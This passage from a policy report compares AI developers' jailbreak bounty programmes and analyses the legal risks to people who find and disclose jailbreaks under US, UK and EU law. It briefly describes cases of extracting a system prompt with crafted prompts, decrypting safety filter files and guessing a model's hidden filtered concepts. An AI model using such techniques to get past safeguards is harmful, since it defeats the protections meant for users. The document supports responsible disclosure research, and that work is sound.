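| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Payment for it | What the ordinary security programme takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, a bounty by application for universal jailbreaks, and an email address for others | Nothing for cyber, up to $35,000 in the bounty | Technical flaws in its websites and apps |
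| OpenAI | A bounty by application for biological jailbreaks, and a form for other model problems | $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | Nothing | Attacks on users' accounts and data, and theft of model parameters |
| Meta | Nowhere in the bounty programme | Nothing | Privacy and security flaws, such as leaked training data |
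| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Nothing | Security flaws in its products |

Skilled testers who want to earn a living also have good reason to choose ordinary security research. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top payment for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Google's terms are the most favourable to finders who want to publish. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence", and that Google asks only for reasonable notice before a finder publishes. But that promise applies to a programme that doesn't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties do pay for them, and require finders to sign an NDA.

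Finders can also report through contests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest helps people who set out to find jailbreaks, but not someone who comes across one elsewhere.

### Bans, contracts and computer-misuse law

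The most likely punishment for testing a chatbot is a closed account, since a company can enforce its terms of use this way without going to court. A casual user can switch to another chatbot, but a researcher who loses access can't check whether a fix worked. In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney had banned him after he posted examples of it reproducing film scenes. He opened a second account to continue, and Midjourney banned that too.

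Criminal prosecution is a smaller but more frightening risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets companies sue over some violations. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court reasoned that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive.

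On that reading, a finder probably commits no CFAA offence by typing forbidden questions into her own account, but she might by reaching other people's chats. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. It's also unclear whether a guard model counts as a barrier, since it blocks certain answers to people who are already allowed to use the system.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can change it.

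A finder's legal risk also depends on whether the finding counts as a "security flaw". A finder whose jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon has a fair claim to be doing security research, but the claim is weaker for someone who decodes a filter's list of political words, even if the list is useful to the public. Developers increase the risk when they classify jailbreaks as content problems, because a prosecutor or a company's lawyer could cite that classification against the finder.

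### Copyright law and extracted filters

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption from section 1201 to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output, which the security exemption might not cover. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea, but the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office acknowledged that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans and restrictive terms, came from companies' control of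 their own platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not have removed those obstacles.

The ruling was disappointing for the researchers but partly reassuring. If ordinary prompting of a chatbot doesn't get around an access control, section 1201 doesn't forbid it, so it needs no exemption. But the Office did not declare all AI testing lawful, and the next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

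Section 1201 matters more when somebody extracts a filter from software on their own device. BlueFalconHD decrypted safety files that Apple had encrypted, and a lawyer could argue that doing so was circumvention. BlueFalconHD could reply that it was security research, if the purpose was to test the safeguard. Rando and colleagues ran less risk with Stable Diffusion, because its code was public and they guessed the hidden concepts without breaking any encryption.

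A company can combine several of these claims in one lawsuit. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The complaint included claims of trade secret theft, breach of contract, computer misuse and circumvention under the DMCA. A competitor seeking an advantage is in a much weaker legal position than a researcher who reports a flaw, but a researcher without a lawyer might still abandon a project after receiving a letter that listed the same four claims.

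### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data. The Act has no defence for good-faith research, so a British finder depends on the developer's permission or on prosecutors' judgement. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding such a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities.

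A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems is somewhat more favourable to people who test chatbots. It requires member states to punish serious cases of unauthorised access that involve getting past a security measure. Its preamble states that breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. But each country writes its own law. Belgium has protected good-faith hackers since 2023 if they report promptly to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, but they need the centre's consent to publish.

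EU copyright law lets anyone with a lawful copy of a program study how it works, and a contract can't take that right away. This helps someone who examines a filter on her own phone, but less so someone who tests a chatbot on a company's servers, because the user never receives a copy.

### What safe harbours leave out

A safe harbour can remove much of this uncertainty because the company most likely to complain promises not to. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. These clauses normally protect only research that the rest of the policy allows, so they may offer little protection for research on jailbreaks.

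In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta authorises testing under the CFAA, promises not to bring DMCA claims over it, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, Meta will make it known that it authorised the testing. But Meta alone decides whether the researcher followed the rules. The protection covers only in-scope products and systems, and for language models Meta asks for reports of privacy and security problems. So someone who gets a Meta model to explain how to make a poison can't safely assume that any of these promises apply.

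The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a similar gap. Anthropic welcomes emails about jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, and its safe harbour protects research that follows the policy. Anthropic may never intend to sue anyone who reports a jailbreak, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out. A cautious finder could write to the address Anthropic gives for questions before she starts testing.

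The xAI security file contains no promise not to sue. It says that people join the bounty at their own risk and caps what they can recover from the company at $200.

A finder who tests a product built on another company's model would need permission from both companies, and the product may not reveal whose model it uses. In the garden shop's case, the finder tested a chatbot that ran through the shop's account with the developer. Even a generous promise from the developer wouldn't stop the shop from complaining, and Meta's rules don't authorise tests of other companies' apps. The developer's monitoring might also flag the shop for her questions about poisons.

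Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that developers offer good-faith safety researchers protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides some of this protection. Its signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against independent outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing other people's data. A signatory also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These terms address the main complaints about bounty NDAs, but they protect evaluators who get access under the code and wouldn't clearly cover the garden shop's finder.

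A company can't waive criminal law, so even a broad safe harbour doesn't protect a finder who keeps illegal material as evidence.

### Would a report help someone sue the developer?

Developers also have legal worries. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, and it helps to prove that the developer knew about the danger. If someone used the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could seek his email as evidence that the developer knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is one reason developers stay silent.

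Ignoring a finder's email gives a company little protection. The finder keeps a copy, and an automated reply is evidence that the email arrived. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to fix the problem and failed. The company has a stronger incentive not to investigate, because an internal memo confirming that the chemical instructions would work is more damaging than an unanswered email whose claims it can still dispute.

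Under US evidence rules, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, which gives some encouragement to fix problems. This protection doesn't cover a report or memo written before the injury, when a finder's warning is most useful.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their suspicion with OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later backed away from it. The testimony shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but the company was also paying people to report biological jailbreaks. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't explain why one developer runs a bounty and another sends an automated reply. Too few staff, too many weak reports or disorganisation could explain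 xAI's silence equally well.

Strict liability would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. They would then gain less from not knowing about a jailbreak and have more reason to want the report before anyone got hurt. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that support was growing in October 2026, but warns that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI.

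Lawmakers could also make a narrower change, barring plaintiffs from using a finder's report to prove negligence if the developer acknowledged the report and fixed the jailbreak within a set time. Victims would lose some evidence against developers that acted promptly, but could still use any report that a developer ignored.
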